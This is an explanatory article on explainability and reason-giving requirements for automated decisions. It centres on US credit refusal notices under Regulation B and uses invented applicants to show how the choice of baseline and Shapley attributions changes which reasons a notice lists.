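# Explainability and reason-giving requirements for automated decision systems

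## What transparency, explanation and reasons mean for an automated decision

An explainability or reason-giving requirement obliges an organisation to account for what its automated decision system concluded about someone. An automated decision system is a program that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation on which the decision is based. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort applications, public offices to calculate benefits, and universities to allocate places. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject.

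Duties to explain automated decisions vary by jurisdiction and type of decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for some high-risk systems. The United States has no general right to an explanation, according to the survey in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, New York City requires bias audits and a notice where employers use automated hiring tools, and a Colorado statute will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. Legislators and engineers use "transparency", "explanation" and "reasons" to mean different things, so this section defines the terms using a single case.

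### One refusal, from data to notice

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank collects her income from the application form and gets her card balances, the length of her credit history and any missed payments from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. A model then turns these data into a score. In this case, the model is a short formula whose weights the bank has fitted to the records of past borrowers. It starts at 600 points, adds 2 for every thousand dollars of income and 4 for every year of credit history, then subtracts 1 for every percentage point of the card limit in use and 40 for every missed payment in the past year. Ana earns $30,000, has three years of credit history, uses 80 per cent of her card limit and has one missed payment on file, so her score is 600 + 60 + 12 − 80 − 40 = 552.

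The bank lends to anyone who scores 590 or more. This cut-off is business policy, not part of the model. A bank willing to take more risk could keep the same formula, set the cut-off at 550 and give Ana her loan. This bank refuses her application and sends her a notice of the refusal.

The bank could disclose something at each of these steps. It could list the categories of data it collects, or show Ana the actual entries in her file. It could reveal that it uses a model, which factors go into it, how much weight each one has, which past borrowers' data it was trained on and how often it errs. It could tell Ana her score, publish the cut-off and explain why it chose that cut-off. It could also say whether an employee looked at the outcome before it became final. The notice could include all of this information or just a sentence expressing regret.

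Much of that information would be identical for every applicant because it describes the system as a whole. Transparency here means that people can find out that the bank uses a system, what data it takes and how it works. An explanation helps someone understand why the system produced a particular result. This formula is so short that transparency nearly provides an explanation as well, since Ana can do the sum herself. Usually, transparency explains much less about a particular result. For example, "We consider income and repayment history" is true of every applicant, accepted or refused, so it doesn't help Ana understand her own case.

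Even when the whole formula is visible, there is more than one way to explain why Ana scored 552. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The size of each input's share depends on the baseline, which is the case used for comparison. The table shows Ana's shares measured against the average applicant and against the average of applicants who score exactly 590.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average applicant | Ana's loss against the average | Applicant at the cut-off | Ana's loss against the cut-off |
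|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 | 66 | 6 |
| Card balances | −80 | −35 | 45 | −72 | 8 |
| Length of history | 12 | 40 | 28 | 16 | 4 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −10 | 30 | −20 | 20 |
| Score (with the starting 600) | 552 | 675 | 123 | 590 | 38 |

Ana's card balances counted most against her when she was compared with the average applicant, but her missed payment counted most when she was compared with someone who only just gets a loan. Both calculations are correct. So if a law requires the bank to give principal reasons (the few factors that a notice names as having counted most against the decision subject), someone must first choose a baseline, and that choice determines which reason Ana's letter lists first.

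A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change, and it needs no baseline. Ana would have got the loan with no missed payment on file (592 points), with her card balances at 42 per cent of the limit, or with an income of $49,000. All three explanations are true, but the bank still has to choose which to send.

### Why a model can be opaque

Ana's bank may refuse to disclose its formula. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) mentions the usual commercial motive, which is that companies fear losing an advantage over competitors. A bank may also want to protect other people's privacy, maintain security, or prevent applicants from gaming the formula. This kind of opacity is deliberate, and a court or legislature can end it by ordering disclosure.

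A disclosure requirement does little for people who cannot use the information disclosed. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) observe in *The Case Against Explainability* that an ordinary person would understand little from a feature-importance chart, and that some people struggle with any bar chart. They infer that a trusted expert would have to interpret the explanation, in which case the person would rely more on the expert than on the explanation. Such reliance can be acceptable, as when people trust engineers about bridges, but it is different from understanding the decision.

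Even experts cannot understand some models. A credit model may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A neural network spreads information across many numerical units, none of which has to represent anything like "income", and Baum and colleagues note that even the developers cannot comprehend its inner workings. Publishing every weight of such a model would satisfy a demand for openness but would not explain its decisions.

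One way to avoid complexity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow or recompute its result directly, as with Ana's scorecard. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) judged that systems which reason in ways familiar to their users were still largely out of reach, but a model can be easy to check without resembling human thought. Anyone can check a scorecard's addition, for example, even though no loan officer thinks in points.

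The other answer is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that is not itself readable. LIME, a well-known example, builds a simple model that behaves like the complex one for inputs close to the case in hand, and then explains the simple model. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be clear and plausible but low in faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the result. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues prefer to call the output of such methods a clue, from which a specialist still has to work out the cause.

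### Explaining and justifying

Even if the bank explains the refusal perfectly, Ana may reply that she understands the calculation but that it is still wrong to hold a short credit history against a 22-year-old. She is then asking for a justification, an account of why the result, or the rule behind it, is right or acceptable. Legal writers often don't separate explanation from justification, since a judge's reasons are supposed to provide both. For Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision. They treat it as one part of the justification, which must also show why the decision is right and just.

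But an explanation of a decision doesn't always justify it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks why only explanations that also justify should matter, when people may most need an explanation after an unjustified decision. If a bank had refused Ana because of her race, it could not justify the refusal, but she would still have good reason to want an accurate explanation.

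Philosophers of action draw a finer distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, motivating reasons, which are the considerations the agent acted on, and explanatory reasons, which explain why the act happened. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. She is faithful, so he has no normative reason to kill her, even on his own terms. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she is unfaithful.

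Suppose the missed payment on Ana's file belongs to a stranger with the same name. The system counted "Ana missed a payment" against her, so that claim functions as a motivating reason. Because the claim is false, it is not a normative reason to refuse her. The explanation of the refusal is that the bureau mixed up two files. A notice could correctly report the claim the system relied on and still leave Ana to discover the mix-up herself.

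Software may not be able to have motivating reasons, because it presumably lacks mental states. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) therefore asks whether accounts of AI should follow the model of motivating or of explanatory reasons in humans. Baum and colleagues choose motivating reasons but do not require awareness, defining a system's reasons as the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. They prefer these to normative reasons because systems make mistakes, and a reader needs to see what the system relied on, even when it was wrong.

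In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert puts a candidate called April among his top three, but the hiring system leaves her out. Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell whether it is biased against Black women or has detected a pattern he missed, such as that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. With the reasons, he can find out whether he and the system differ over the facts or over how they should count. The example also shows a weakness in counterfactual explanations. If Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale to admit her, he still does not know whether the bribe counted against April in itself or only cancelled the credit for her degree.

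Baum and colleagues concede that a complex system may contain no reasoning process of the required kind, or one that humans cannot access or understand. They propose approximating such a system with a simpler one, as LIME does, but this again raises the question of whether the approximation is faithful to the original.

Some regulators want justification as well. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) quotes guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, that ask an organisation to tell people which categories of data it uses and "why these categories are considered pertinent". No attribution method can provide that justification. The table above shows how much Ana's short history counted against her, but not whether a bank ought to consider it.

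### What people want reasons for

The most practical purpose is to correct errors. To do this, Ana needs to see the entries in her file, or at least get a notice that mentions the missed payment. If the bank named only the largest factor relative to the average applicant, she would learn about her card balances but not about the stranger's debt.

Contestability is the decision subject's ability to challenge the decision effectively. It requires both reasons and someone with the power to change the result. Reasons help Ana frame her objection and judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and they leave a record for whoever reviews the case.

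Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), list three aims for explanations: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and change their behaviour to get a better result next time. Advice about behaviour has to concern things a person can change. Ana can pay down her credit cards, but she can't lengthen her credit history except by waiting, however much it counts towards her score.

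Advocates of these rules also hope to expose discrimination. A single letter does little to reveal it, because Ana cannot see how the bank treated other applicants with finances like hers. A final purpose is to show respect, since giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can weigh and criticise them, even if she cannot appeal. Philosophers disagree about which of these purposes, if any, means that people are owed reasons for decisions about them.

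Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that machine explanations serve most of the purposes that reasons serve in law. A human official who must write down reasons slows down, thinks about reputation and may decide differently, whereas a prediction model computes the same number whether or not another program explains it afterwards. They argue that such explanations are good at strengthening the decision-maker's authority, and cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Their argument is strong for the model but weaker for the bank that uses it, because a manager who has to defend "length of credit history" in thousands of letters may well drop it from the formula. They accept that explanations may have some effect on designers and assume it is small, but they offer no measurement of it.

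### What American law asks of human decision-makers

One can look at what explanations courts and statutes already demand of people, rather than ask what an ideal explanation would be. A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard did this for the United States in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017).

They found little consistency in when the law demands an explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but a jury need not explain why it believed a witness. A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone must pay regardless of any explanation. Couples once had to prove grounds for divorce but no longer do. The group identified three conditions that usually hold when society expects an explanation: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was mistaken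 would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The third condition fits automated decisions poorly. Ana has no grounds to suspect a mixed-up file until somebody tells her about the missed payment. Accordingly, under American credit law, lenders must give refused applicants their reasons whether or not the applicants suspect a mistake.

On content the group found much more agreement. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the result, and so should answer at least one of these questions:

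- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases alike?

None of them requires looking inside the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trace the bits through a program to explain its decision, just as nobody traces the signals through a loan officer's neurons. An examiner can instead vary the inputs and watch the output, which also lets a company keep its trade secrets. They therefore treat the explanation system as separate from the decision system and propose testing one against the other. Write f(x) for the model's result on a person's data x, and eₓ for the simple rule offered to explain that result. The rule is locally faithful if eₓ(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ that differs only slightly from x. For example, the rule "the bank refuses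 when card balances exceed 42 per cent of the limit" matches Ana's model as long as the examiner varies only the balances. If the examiner deletes the missed payment, however, the rule still predicts a refusal but the model grants the loan. The examiner can count how often the two agree, so a regulator could require agreement in a set proportion of cases.

This test is useful, but it doesn't fully check faithfulness. If two factors rise and fall together in the examiner's variations, a rule based on the wrong one can still match the system's result every time. The method has a similar limit with discrimination. If changing only the applicant's race changes the result, race played a part, but an unchanged result doesn't rule that out, because the system may have reconstructed race from other data, such as shopping patterns. The group concludes that designers must be allowed to collect protected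 characteristics, strictly for testing, and adds that some discrimination is visible only in statistics over many decisions.

They recommended holding AI systems, for the time being, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. Decision-makers could then not use software to avoid accountability, and manufacturers would not have to build explanations into simple devices such as toasters. They judged such explanations generally feasible but sometimes onerous, because engineers must know in advance which terms people will ask about and make the system store a record of what it did. Unlike a doctor, who can reconstruct a diagnosis when a patient sues, a program cannot reconstruct a decision if it has deleted its inputs.

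### Six things a requirement must fix

A legislator who has decided that people should get "an explanation" has left most of the rule unwritten. Six matters remain.

1. **Who owes the account.** It could be the bank that refused the loan, a bureau that calculated the score or the firm that built the model. Where these are different companies, the bank may not know the formula and the bureau may not know the cut-off.

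2. **To whom.** Ana is one candidate. Others are the employee who has to act on a recommendation, as Herbert does, a regulator, a court or the public at large. A file that satisfies an auditor may be useless to Ana.

3. **When.** Before the decision there is only the system to describe. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find this division in the GDPR's preamble, which mentions "specific information" separately from an explanation of the decision reached. Afterwards, the account may come automatically or on request, and a right to request reaches only those who know they have it.

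4. **With what content.** The candidates are a description of the system, the data on file, principal reasons, a full attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a justification. Ana could receive any one of these without the rest.

5. **In what form.** This covers language, length and layout, and whether the account is a fixed text or something the reader can question further. Baum and colleagues suggest giving the most relevant reasons first and more detail on request, since surplus information leaves the reader to sort out what matters.

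6. **How anyone checks compliance.** It is easy to verify that a letter went out and that it contains reasons. Whether the reasons are true is harder, and Ana is in no position to tell. Her interests and the bank's are opposed, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out, and there are known techniques for manipulating post-hoc explanations. An inspector would need the model as it stood on the day of the refusal, Ana's data as the model received them, and the means to run the one on the other.

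## Credit refusals in the United States: stating the principal reasons

For about half a century, lenders in the United States have had to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. The duty grew out of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974. The Act and Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement it, took effect on 28 October 1975. Their basic purpose was to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status (Koon, 1977).

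The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, colour, religion, national origin and age to the prohibited grounds, and retitled the Act's central section "Prohibited discrimination; reasons for adverse action". The duty to give reasons attracted less notice than the new grounds. Jim Cannon's White House memorandum *H.R. 6516* (1976), which recommended that the President approve the bill, listed the new grounds but described the rest only as "a number of other changes". The rewritten Regulation B took effect in March 1977.

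Legislators expected a lender who had to explain refusals to be less likely to discriminate, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They also wanted to educate consumers, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies as a primary goal in the legislative history. Deterring discrimination requires the stated reasons to be true, since a lender could otherwise hide a racist refusal behind a harmless reason. Educating consumers requires reasons that the applicant can understand and act on, and a true reason may not meet either condition.

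### What the notice must contain

Under Regulation B, "adverse action" includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

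The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Its current *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was one, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

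The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" in the notice without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant therefore receives a limited explanation of the decision and no justification for it.

Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a creditor must give for refusing credit, but the CFPB advises in its commentary that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* treats four as a legal maximum, which is stricter than the regulation or the commentary.

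When a lender scores an application and an employee then reviews it, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passed the scoring but the employee refused the application, the lender must give the employee's reasons. If the score fell in a grey band and the employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses an application because of a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, must disclose that fact.

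A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires another list in many of these letters. It applies to anyone who acts against a person because of a credit report, including employers and landlords. If a credit score contributed to the decision, the letter must give the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The Federal Reserve (2011) added credit scores and related information to the model notices in Regulation B after Congress extended this duty.

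Listing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because those factors explain the score rather than the lender's refusal. Ana's credit bureau might report that heavy card use lowered her score, while her bank refused her because its own formula also counts income. A letter listing only the bureau's factors would leave out the bank's reasons.

### How to pick the reasons out of a score

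A scoring formula uses every factor for every applicant, so the lender has to decide which ones were "principal". In its commentary, the CFPB describes two acceptable methods. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces "substantially similar" results, a phrase the commentary does not define.

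FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that many lenders use a third baseline, in addition to the two in the commentary. They measure how far the applicant fell below the highest score that the model can give. The choice of baseline changed which reason came first for Ana, and it can move the first reason to last place.

Take Ben, another invented applicant, whose lender uses this formula:

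Score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 5 × debt ratio (in per cent) + 2 × months since a missed payment

The debt ratio is the share of an applicant's income that goes to paying debts. The lender counts the months since a missed payment, up to 60, and approves anyone who scores 400 or more. Ben earns $40,000, has a debt ratio of 30 per cent and missed a payment 20 months ago. He scores 300 + 160 − 150 + 40 = 350, so the lender refuses him.

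| Factor | Ben | Average applicant | Points lost against the average | Best attainable value | Points lost against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 40 | 50 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 100 | 4 × 60 = 240 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 30 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 | 5 × 30 = 150 |
| Months since a missed payment | 20 | 50 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 60 | 2 × 40 = 80 |
| Score | 350 | 475 | 125 | 820 | 470 |

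If Ben is compared with the average applicant, his missed payment is the first reason for refusal and his debt ratio is the last. Comparing him with the best attainable values instead puts his income first and moves the missed payment to last.

The second ranking is biased toward income. An applicant can lose at most 120 points for a missed payment, because the lender stops counting at 60 months, but she loses 4 points for every $1,000 her income is below $100,000. Income therefore outranks the missed payment for everyone who earns less than $70,000, even someone who missed a payment this month. With this baseline, the notices would reflect the range of each scale more than the differences between applicants.

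Ben's lender could avoid the problem by naming all three factors. A lender whose model has 15 or 20 factors cannot do this if the notice has room for only four, so the baseline determines which reasons the applicant sees. A method that reverses the order of the factors seems unlikely to count as producing substantially similar results, but a lender could defend it where the same four factors usually ranked highest.

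Ben can also ask what would have got him the loan. He was 50 points short, so he would have passed with an income of $52,500, a debt ratio of 20 per cent, or another 25 months without a missed payment. Reducing his debts is probably the quickest option, yet neither ranking puts the debt ratio first. The CFPB's other method, which compares him with applicants who only just pass, might do so. If those applicants average an income of $44,000, a debt ratio of 24 per cent and 22 months since a missed payment, their score is exactly 400. Compared with them, Ben loses 30 points on his debt ratio, 16 on income and 4 on the missed payment.

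Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline of this kind, close to the approval line. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approved her, so they would compare her with people who met the standard, not people who far exceeded it. The argument is persuasive if the notice is meant to guide the applicant's next steps. But the commentary doesn't require this baseline, and equally allows the average of all applicants.

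Even with a baseline near the approval line, a lender must choose whom to compare the applicant with, because many different people narrowly pass. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured the effect of this choice. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records and a lender that refused the riskiest 20 per cent. They then compared each refused applicant in their sample with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one run they chose the 50 at random, and in another they chose those the model treated most like the applicant. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of the refused applicants.

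Model errors mattered much less. Sudjianto and Burakov had written the true risk formula themselves, so they could substitute it for the fitted model. When they did, the leading reason stayed the same for 93 per cent of applicants.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 card limit. The random group also used 53 per cent of their limits, so card use explained almost none of the difference in risk, and late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits, so card use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change in reasons was unusually large. Both groups had narrowly passed, so a lender could present either comparison as a fair reading of the commentary's first method.

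### Shapley values

In Ben's formula, each factor adds or subtracts points on its own, so anyone can see how many points Ben lost on each one. Complex models combine factors. A high debt ratio might matter only for people with short credit histories, which makes it unclear how many of the lost points to attribute to each factor. Lenders often divide the points using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the factors are the players, and the amount divided is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

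For a model with n factors, which together form the set N, the share of factor k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of factors in N that does not contain k.

Here v(S) is the model's score for a hypothetical applicant with Ben's values for the factors in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when factor k also switches from the baseline's value to Ben's. |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k.

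To calculate factor k's share, we change the baseline applicant's factors to Ben's values one at a time and record how much the score moves when factor k changes. The share is the average of that movement over every possible order. The shares always add up to the whole difference between the two scores, and a factor that never changes the score gets a share of zero.

With the average applicant as the baseline, the score starts at 475. If income switches first, it falls to 435. The debt ratio then takes it to 410 and the missed payment to 350. If the missed payment switches first, the score falls from 475 to 415, which is again a loss of 60. In a linear formula the order never matters. If wₖ is the weight of factor k, xₖ Ben's value and bₖ the baseline's, the second bracket equals wₖ(xₖ − bₖ) whatever is in S. The fractions add up to 1, so

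φₖ = wₖ(xₖ − bₖ).

This gives 4 × (40 − 50) = −40 for income, −5 × (30 − 25) = −25 for the debt ratio and 2 × (20 − 50) = −60 for the missed payment. These match the losses against the average in the table, in the same order. The same formula gives −240, −150 and −80 when the best attainable values are the baseline. Shapley's method divides the difference between two applicants but does not specify which applicant to use as the baseline.

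SHAP, the best-known software version, can instead define v(S) as the average score of all applicants who share Ben's values for the factors in S. For a linear formula with independent inputs, the result is the same, because Ben's income carries no information about his debt ratio and every factor outside S stays at its average. The results differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose people who earn $40,000 have an average debt ratio of 28 per cent, not 25. When income comes first in the order, it is then assigned a loss of 55 points, 15 of which come from the higher debt ratio that usually goes with a low income.

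Splitting a joint effect between two factors can also keep a useful reason off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model in which a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. When the factors are added one at a time, the second of the joint pair gets all 4 units and the first gets none, so each averages 2 across the possible orders. A notice limited to two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries, even though removing the heavy card use alone would cut the risk by 4, more than removing either listed factor. If the card balance in her file were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

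Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason even though together they caused the penalty. Shapley values handle this case sensibly, but neither method is best for all models, and the commentary contains no instructions for lenders on joint effects.

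### From attributions to reason codes

To prepare the notice, lenders translate the list of numbers into reason codes, which are short standard phrases that often have a number attached. FinRegLab distinguishes codes that come from a fixed rule, such as a refusal for bankruptcy, from codes that reflect how the model predicted the applicant's risk. Lenders that apply a simple cut-off to a purchased credit score usually take the codes from the score's supplier. Those with complex models of their own mostly compute attributions after the fact, group related inputs and attach a phrase to each group.

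Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo published a complete version of this procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). They trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated card customers, with ten pieces of information about each. The network estimated each customer's probability of default, and they set it to refuse anyone above 25 per cent. Their baseline was a favourable profile, with each input at its 75th percentile. The model gave this profile a default risk of 1.6 per cent.

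Nair and colleagues' first refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4 per cent. They split the difference from the baseline among the factors on the log-odds scale, where such models often have a simpler form. This scale is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. The applicant's low credit age accounted for about 60 per cent of the difference, and inquiries in the past 12 months for 31 per cent. Card inquiries over 24 months, which largely duplicate the 12-month count, accounted for another 6 per cent. They then treated the two inquiry counts as one factor, so the finished explanation had two reasons, credit age and the number of inquiries.

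Grouping made more difference for their second applicant, whose predicted risk was 85.8 per cent. The four largest individual inputs were accounts 30 days late (31 per cent), the amount overdue (29), credit age (27) and accounts 60 days late (17). A notice listing these four as reasons would have mentioned late payment three times. After grouping, late payment accounted for 76 per cent and credit age for 30, while the applicant's balances counted slightly in her favour.

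Grouping related inputs also has technical advantages. The Shapley calculation scores mixed applicants, some of whom could not exist, such as a person who owes an overdue amount but has no overdue accounts. A model's output for an impossible person is unreliable. Switching related inputs together avoids many such mixtures. It also reduces computation, since a full calculation for n inputs needs 2ⁿ scores, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues still consider twenty inputs manageable. Tools for models with hundreds of inputs approximate the result from samples, and FinRegLab warns that too few samples make it noisy. When FinRegLab tested such tools on credit models, some but not all reliably found the inputs that mattered.

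Nair and colleagues also want lenders to constrain the model so that more late payments, for example, can never lower the predicted risk. Without such constraints, a reason code can be accurate but of little use. In some complex models, heavier use of a credit card raises the predicted risk for one customer and lowers it for another. FinRegLab points out that an applicant whose notice named "use of available credit over time" would not know whether to use the card more or less.

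Broad phrases carry a similar risk. The sample form in Regulation B lists about two dozen reasons, among them "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Some lenders are more specific, writing that the applicant had too many card payments more than 30 days late, so she knows what to look for in her file. FinRegLab observes that a model with 1,500 inputs requires a lender to condense far more information into its stated reasons than a model with 15, and gives the lender more opportunity to hide a factor it would rather not disclose.

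### What the regulator said about complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB considered lenders whose algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. It concluded that the duty to state the principal reasons applies equally to every credit decision, even when the lender does not understand its technology well enough to comply. On this reading, a lender that cannot find out why its model refused people cannot lawfully use the model to refuse them.

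The CFPB also told lenders to validate any post-hoc method they used to find the reasons, and warned that validation "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not specify a test or a pass mark, and FinRegLab reports that lenders therefore used their own judgement about which methods were reliable enough.

The second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the sample form. Some lenders ticked the nearest phrase on the list even when their model had relied on a different reason. The CFPB stated that this breaks the law. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, the lender may not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it believes that her profession predicts her income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would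 likely have to disclose the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. Few customers would guess that where they use their cards could lower their credit limits, so the CFPB considered specific reasons especially important when a model uses data from outside the application and the credit file.

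### The withdrawal of 2025 and the rule of 2026

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, when it cancelled 67 guidance documents. It had issued the circulars as general statements of policy, which impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The duty to state the principal reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the withdrawal affected none of the provisions on principal reasons.

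Much of what the circulars contained is also in those older texts. The CFPB took the ban on ticking the closest reason listed on a sample form from Regulation B's own notes to the forms, and the accuracy requirement from the commentary. Lenders no longer have the circulars' worked examples or their explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanation methods. An applicant who is told "insufficient projected income" when the actual reason was her profession can still argue that the stated reason is inaccurate, but she can no longer cite a current CFPB statement that says so. State attorneys general can also enforce federal consumer finance law, and they may read it more strictly than the CFPB now does.

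On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that did amend Regulation B. As the law firm Cooley summarises it in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule made three changes with effect from 21 July 2026:

- It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender had not intended this.
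- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It placed new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

A separate final rule changed the collection of data on small-business lending (KPMG, 2026). Neither rule changed the duty to give principal reasons or the methods for selecting them.

The first change nevertheless affects what a notice can achieve. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens enforcement of fair lending law. Suppose a lender's notices often name "length of residence", and this factor excludes many more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Before July 2026, someone who collected enough of these notices could have used them to start a case based on that disparity. Under the amended regulation, she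 would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity. The notices can help prove this only if they are truthful, and a lender that discriminates on purpose has the strongest motive to give false reasons.

### Do applicants understand the notices?

There is little evidence on whether consumers understand the notices, and much of it comes from companies in the credit industry. CNNMoney (2014) reported a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore, which develops credit scores. More than 75 per cent of the lenders worried that consumers did not understand the notices, and only 10 per cent thought their customers understood reason codes well. Part of the problem was wording such as that of code 39, "Your worst bankcard or revolving account status is delinquent or derogatory", meaning that the file showed a payment at least 30 days late. Only 10 per cent of the lenders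 translated their notices into Spanish.

The survey recorded lenders' beliefs rather than applicants' understanding, and it is now more than a decade old. VantageScore has since written more informative codes and runs a website that explains them, but confusion still seems widespread. The more recent *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports that 63% of the 2,199 cardholders surveyed by the trade publication PYMNTS said they had no clear understanding of how card companies set their limits. However, the question was about credit limits in general, and many of those people may never have received a notice. Neither survey tracked whether refused applicants later corrected an error or obtained a loan, which would be a better test of whether the notices educate applicants.

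A different format might not help much. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared how people rated three formats for explaining loan decisions, including rankings of the most important factors and counterfactual explanations. People preferred rankings to counterfactuals for approvals, but their ratings did not differ significantly between formats for refusals, where the law requires reasons. These ratings measure what people like, and people may like explanations that don't help them.

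*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who consider the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, a long-standing complaint. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested this complaint on consumer finance models and found that standard attribution methods often highlighted factors that an applicant could not change, or whose change would not have led to approval. It calls these "reasons without recourse". A notice that lists them can still be accurate and lawful, because the CFPB requires lenders to state the factors that counted most, not the ones the applicant could most easily improve. Ben's lender could comply by listing the missed payment first. Ben would then conclude from the letter that he has to wait, when paying down his debts would get him the loan sooner.

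## Public authorities in France and Canada: a list of contents and a scale of duties

An American lender meets its legal duty to give reasons by naming the factors that counted most against an applicant. Public authorities generally owe a fuller account, because they may act only within the powers the law gives them. They have to identify the legal rule they applied and the facts they found, and show how the rule leads from those facts to the decision. A court can then check whether the authority interpreted the rule correctly, whether the evidence supports the facts, and whether the decision follows.

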